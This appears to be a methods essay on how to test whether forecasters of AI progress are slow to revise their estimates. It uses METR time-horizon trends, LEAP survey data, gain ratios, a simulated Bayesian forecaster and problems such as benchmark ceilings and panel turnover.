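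The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey from spring 2026 shows why forecasts for a single date are not enough. The experts' medians for the 80% time horizon imply growth of 1.7 doublings a year until December 2026, but only about 0.3 a year after that. The superforecasters, who expected an 8-hour time horizon by 2028, had medians that imply about 0.6 doublings a year after December 2026. A survey limited to 2026 would have missed this expected slowdown. However, these are group medians from two differently worded questions, so some of the slowdown may come from the wording.

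### Measuring the gain

Two successive rounds give an estimate of a forecaster's gain:

gain = change in implied growth / (latest growth − previous implied growth)

A forecaster's gain is the ratio of her revision to the surprise that preceded it. This ratio is erratic when the surprise is small, so researchers should estimate it by regressing revisions on surprises over many rounds. They should then calculate the gain of the best model that anyone could have fitted at each date. The forecaster lags only to the extent that her gain is smaller than the model's.

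*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) estimated that METR's time horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 210 days historically. These rates equal 2.70 and 1.74 doublings a year. Suppose a forecaster who had expected the historical pace raised her estimate to 2.0, while the best forecasting model would have moved to 2.1. Her gain, the share of the gap between the two rates that she closed, is 0.27, and the model's is 0.38. Her estimate is 0.7 doublings a year below the recent pace, but only 0.1 of that is lag, because the model's estimate is also 0.6 below it.

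The model used for comparison has to be one that people could have chosen at the time. Researchers could start from the eight curves that Epoch AI compared and, at each date, pick the one that had predicted best so far. They would have to leave out the separate line for reasoning models until such models existed. Early on, there would have been little data to fit. *METR time horizons now 10x year* notes that METR's first suggestion of a faster trend in 2024 rested on six data points. Even a good model can underestimate progress. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, extrapolating its capability scores from September 2024 would have done so slightly. A forecaster who underestimated progress by the same amount was not lagging behind that extrapolation.

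The choice of trend can reverse the verdict. When Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time in early 2026, he moved from 2.18 to 3.00 doublings a year. Kokotajlo and colleagues report a smaller change for Lifland, from 2.18 to 2.67. The table calculates their gains from two trends that METR published in January:

| Trend used as latest growth | Doublings a year | Kokotajlo's gain | Lifland's gain |
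| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2023 (131 days) | 2.79 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| Since 2024 (89 days) | 4.10 | 0.43 | 0.25 |

Kokotajlo revised his forecast by more than the longer trend implied, but by less than half of what the shorter one implied. Researchers therefore have to choose the model, or a rule for choosing it, before they see the revisions.

### Why large revisions can mislead

It is tempting to rank forecasters by how far they move when news arrives. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, explain why this fails. They gave seven language models 40 forecasting questions whose answers were known, with four levels of evidence, from none to a full briefing. They measured how much the probability of the true outcome rose per level. If that probability never falls along the way, its slope cannot exceed

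0.4 × (1 − starting probability)

A model that starts at 50% can gain at most 20 points per level, and one that starts at 90% can gain at most 4. The second model looks unresponsive because it was already nearly right. When Jenkins and Cardei accounted for the accuracy of the starting forecast, the link between updating and final accuracy became about three times as strong.

The tests used language models, but the arithmetic applies to people too. In LEAP, the superforecasters raised their forecasts of AI's impact about twice as much as the experts did. The superforecasters had also started lower, so their larger revision doesn't show that they update faster.

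Hindsight can bias the choice of evidence. The average probability assigned to the true outcome rose from 52% to 69% when the language model that prepared the briefings had information about the outcomes, but only to 57% when it did not. Someone who lists the important AI news of 2025 with hindsight will tend to pick items that pointed the right way, and will then find that forecasters ignored them. The panel's organisers should decide in advance what kinds of news count.

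Dividing each revision by the surprise, as the gain does, removes most of the advantage of a bad start. But random noise in people's answers can still inflate the estimate. If a forecaster accidentally writes too low a number, the next surprise looks larger, and so does her correction. Let k be her true gain, V the variance of the true surprises and n the variance of the noise in her reported growth. The regression then estimates

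(k × V + n) / (V + n)

If the true gain is 0.10 and the noise is a tenth as large as V, the estimated gain is 0.18, so a slow forecaster would seem almost twice as responsive as she is. Researchers can measure the noise and correct for it by asking each question twice per round, in different forms.

### Separating the causes

A purely adaptive forecaster uses only past scores to update, so other news, such as a new training method, should predict her errors. Lifland and colleagues were not purely adaptive in November 2026, when they changed their forecast dates after reading METR's assessment of Anthropic.

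Another sign of lag is a gain that doesn't rise after several surprises in the same direction. A forecaster at Redwood Research described giving more weight to a repeated surprise. Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 were well above the forecaster's expectations, but the forecaster updated only a little at first, since some models will always be large jumps. When Opus 4.6 beat expectations again, the forecaster gave the surprise more weight. Someone weighing the chance of a break in the trend should react this way, although the evidence is the forecaster's own account of a single episode.

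Errors at different forecast distances help to show what a forecaster got wrong. By the earlier formulas, the three-year error in doublings should exceed the one-year error by these factors:

| Cause | Three-year error divided by one-year error |
| --- | --- |
| Wrong estimate of the present level | 1 |
| Aiming low because growth varies randomly | 1.7 |
| Wrong growth rate, while actual growth is constant | 3 |
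| Growth keeps rising, gain of 0.25 | 5.2 |
| Growth keeps rising, gain of 1 | 7.8 |

A ratio near 3 suggests that the forecaster had the wrong growth rate, but it doesn't show whether she was slow to revise or reasonably unsure, because both produce the same ratio. The pattern for aiming low also assumes that she knows the average growth rate. If she is unsure of it, her safety margin grows faster the further ahead she forecasts, which can look like lag.

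When a trend slows, a lagging forecaster predicts too much progress, whereas someone who habitually aims low usually still predicts too little. A slowdown would therefore let researchers distinguish lag from pessimism. They would still need the comparison with the real-time model to distinguish lag from rational doubt, because a good Bayesian also takes time to recognise a slowdown.

### An illustration with two forecasters

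The following simulation uses invented data. It takes the eight quarters of growth from the earlier break-detection example and adds four quarters of exactly 0.75 doublings each. One forecaster is a Bayesian who starts with a 5% probability that growth has risen from 0.43 to 0.75. The other always uses a gain of 0.10. Both begin by expecting growth of 0.45.

| Quarter | Latest growth | Estimate with fixed gain | Bayesian's estimate | Bayesian's gain for the next figure |
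| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | – | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.04 |

The Bayesian has the lower estimate for six quarters and overtakes the other forecaster in the seventh, so a researcher who stopped after six might conclude that she revises more slowly. She differs from the other forecaster in how her gain changes. If p is her probability of a break, a small increase in the next growth figure raises her estimate by p × (1 − p) times that increase. The multiplier is this simple because the break and the noise have the same size here. Her gain is therefore largest when she is most unsure and falls again as she becomes convinced.

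Now suppose that researchers know both rules and want to find out which one a person is using. They start at even odds. Each round, they compare her reported growth rate with the two paths. If the paths differ by D and her answers contain noise with standard deviation σ, the logarithm of the odds for the correct rule rises by an average of

D² / (2σ²)

The number of rounds it takes for this average to reach 95% confidence depends heavily on the noise:

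| Noise in reported growth, doublings a quarter | Effect on a one-year forecast | Rounds needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 6% | 3 |
| 0.05 | 15% | 10 |
| 0.08 | 25% | 15 |
| 0.10 | 32% | Never |

In the last case, later rounds add almost no evidence because both estimates approach 0.75. Averaging forecasts from a panel can help. If 25 people used the same rule and each had independent noise of 0.10, their average would have noise of 0.02, and three rounds would be enough. Real panels would need more rounds because people use different rules and researchers don't know their starting probabilities.

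Comparing the two forecasters' accuracy would be a much weaker test. Even in the third year, when the Bayesian is clearly ahead, the expected difference between their squared errors on one-quarter forecasts is only about half its standard error.

### How many independent errors there are

A new model usually raises scores on many benchmarks at once, so forecasts of those benchmarks tend to be wrong together. If N errors have equal variance and every pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as the average of

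N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent errors. For 20 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.8, this is 20/16.2, or about 1.2. An infinite number of such benchmarks would be worth only 1.25. With 20 independent errors, an average error of about 0.45 standard deviations would be two standard errors from zero. With a correlation of 0.8, it would have to be 1.8.

Repeating the survey helps more than adding benchmarks. If errors in different years were independent, collecting those 20 forecasts in each of five years would provide about as much information as six independent errors.

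Researchers can measure a forecaster's lag relative to a model without waiting for the outcome by comparing the two forecasts on the same question. Her error minus the model's error equals the model's forecast minus hers, because the outcome cancels. Researchers still need outcomes to check whether the model forecasts better than she does.

Much of the data also comes from one source. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audits a selected record of AI progress up to August 2026, in which METR's time horizon programme supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results. Costa calculates that this concentration is equivalent to having only 1.85 equally represented sources. A flaw in METR's tasks would affect all 52 results. Only 7 of the 62 AI systems in the audit had both a time horizon and an estimate of training compute, so researchers can hardly test whether news about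 compute predicts errors in time horizon forecasts.

### Benchmarks and panels that change

The ten quarterly rounds of such a test take two and a half years, but Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often reach their limits within two. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), its original time horizon tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, which is too short to measure a model that can do a week's work. A ceiling also hides forecast errors, because a model's score cannot show how far its ability exceeds the ceiling. In the survey about 2025, Epoch AI found that some forecasts for RE-Bench were above 1.82, its estimate of the highest possible score. An index that links overlapping benchmarks can continue after one of them reaches its ceiling, as long as some models take both the old tests and the new ones.

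Scores are noisy even below the ceiling. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* points out that the confidence intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although the models were released 15 months apart and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was clearly more capable. Quarterly growth calculated from such figures would be mostly noise. METR also measures some models late and skips others, so the organisers should date each surprise by the score's publication rather than the model's release.

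A new version of a benchmark can make an accurate forecast look as if it lagged. When METR replaced its task suite in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Costa compared seven models on both versions and found that one doubling on the old tasks corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new ones (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). A forecast of two doublings that was correct on the old tasks would therefore appear too low by a factor of 1.3 on the new ones. Costa estimates that researchers would need about 31 models measured on both versions to detect a 10% difference between them.

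The OSWorld benchmark changes continuously. Its maintainers replaced or altered most of the tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of its tasks depend on live web data. The survey's outcome for OSWorld also changed from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI published its analysis, which doubled the median forecast's error from 6.3 points to 12.6. For RE-Bench, the outcome came from only five of the seven tasks.

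Some questions never get an outcome, like the one about OpenAI's risk rating for persuasion. When a benchmark disappears because models have mastered it, dropping the question removes forecasts that were probably too low. Organisers can limit this bias by naming a replacement benchmark in advance, or by treating the last score as a lower bound.

A panel's average forecast can change when its membership changes, even if nobody revises their forecast. If 20 newcomers replace members of a 100-person panel, and each expects one more doubling a year than the person they replace, the average rises by 0.2 doublings a year. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem by comparing only people who had answered both times. People who stay may still differ from those who leave, so the organisers should also check whether the two groups had similar forecasts at the start.

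Selective answering causes a similar problem. Every question in the AI Futures Project's survey for 2026 is optional, so people may skip the benchmarks they find hardest to predict. Scoring choices also matter. Lifland and Kokotajlo got different results for *AI 2027* depending on whether they averaged over categories or over individual predictions. A panel should publish its scoring rule before the outcomes are known and score every question it asked.

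### Tests that published forecasts can support

Existing forecasts allow partial versions of most of these tests:

| Test | Usable record | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average error | The 2022 tournament, the 2025 survey and LEAP | Few independent outcomes |
| Correlation of revisions | The AI Futures Project's updates | Few revisions, and changing methods |
| Gain compared with a real-time model | Kokotajlo's and Lifland's doubling times | One revision each |
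| Response to other news | The AI Futures Project's November update | One event |
| Growth of errors with distance | LEAP's time horizon questions | Later outcomes still unknown |
| Errors after a slowdown | Extrapolations of the 2018 compute trend | No comparable slowdown in capability |

The first test is the most complete, and it supports the claim that many recent forecasts were too low. It cannot show that forecasters were slow to revise, because a model fitted to the data available at the time might also have forecast too low. Researchers could now compare forecasts with such a model for the ECI and the time horizon, since both have dated scores and many forecasts are public. They would have to reconstruct which scores each forecaster could have seen.

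The AI Futures Project has the best public record of individual revisions, but its methods keep improving. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, its forecasters also began to use two alternatives to METR's time horizon to estimate dates. One is revenue, and the other, which they prefer, is how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. If the project published a forecast from the old method alongside each new forecast, readers could separate changes of method from responses to news.

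LEAP is closest to what the full test requires because it surveys the same people repeatedly. It should run for three years, which allows about 12 quarterly rounds, slightly more than the ten in the illustration with moderate noise. So far it has repeated only one question, about AI's impact by 2040, and the answers are on a scale from 1 to 10 that can't be converted into a growth rate. Asking for the time horizon at three fixed dates in every quarterly round would produce a series of implied growth rates for each member, which could be compared with a model.
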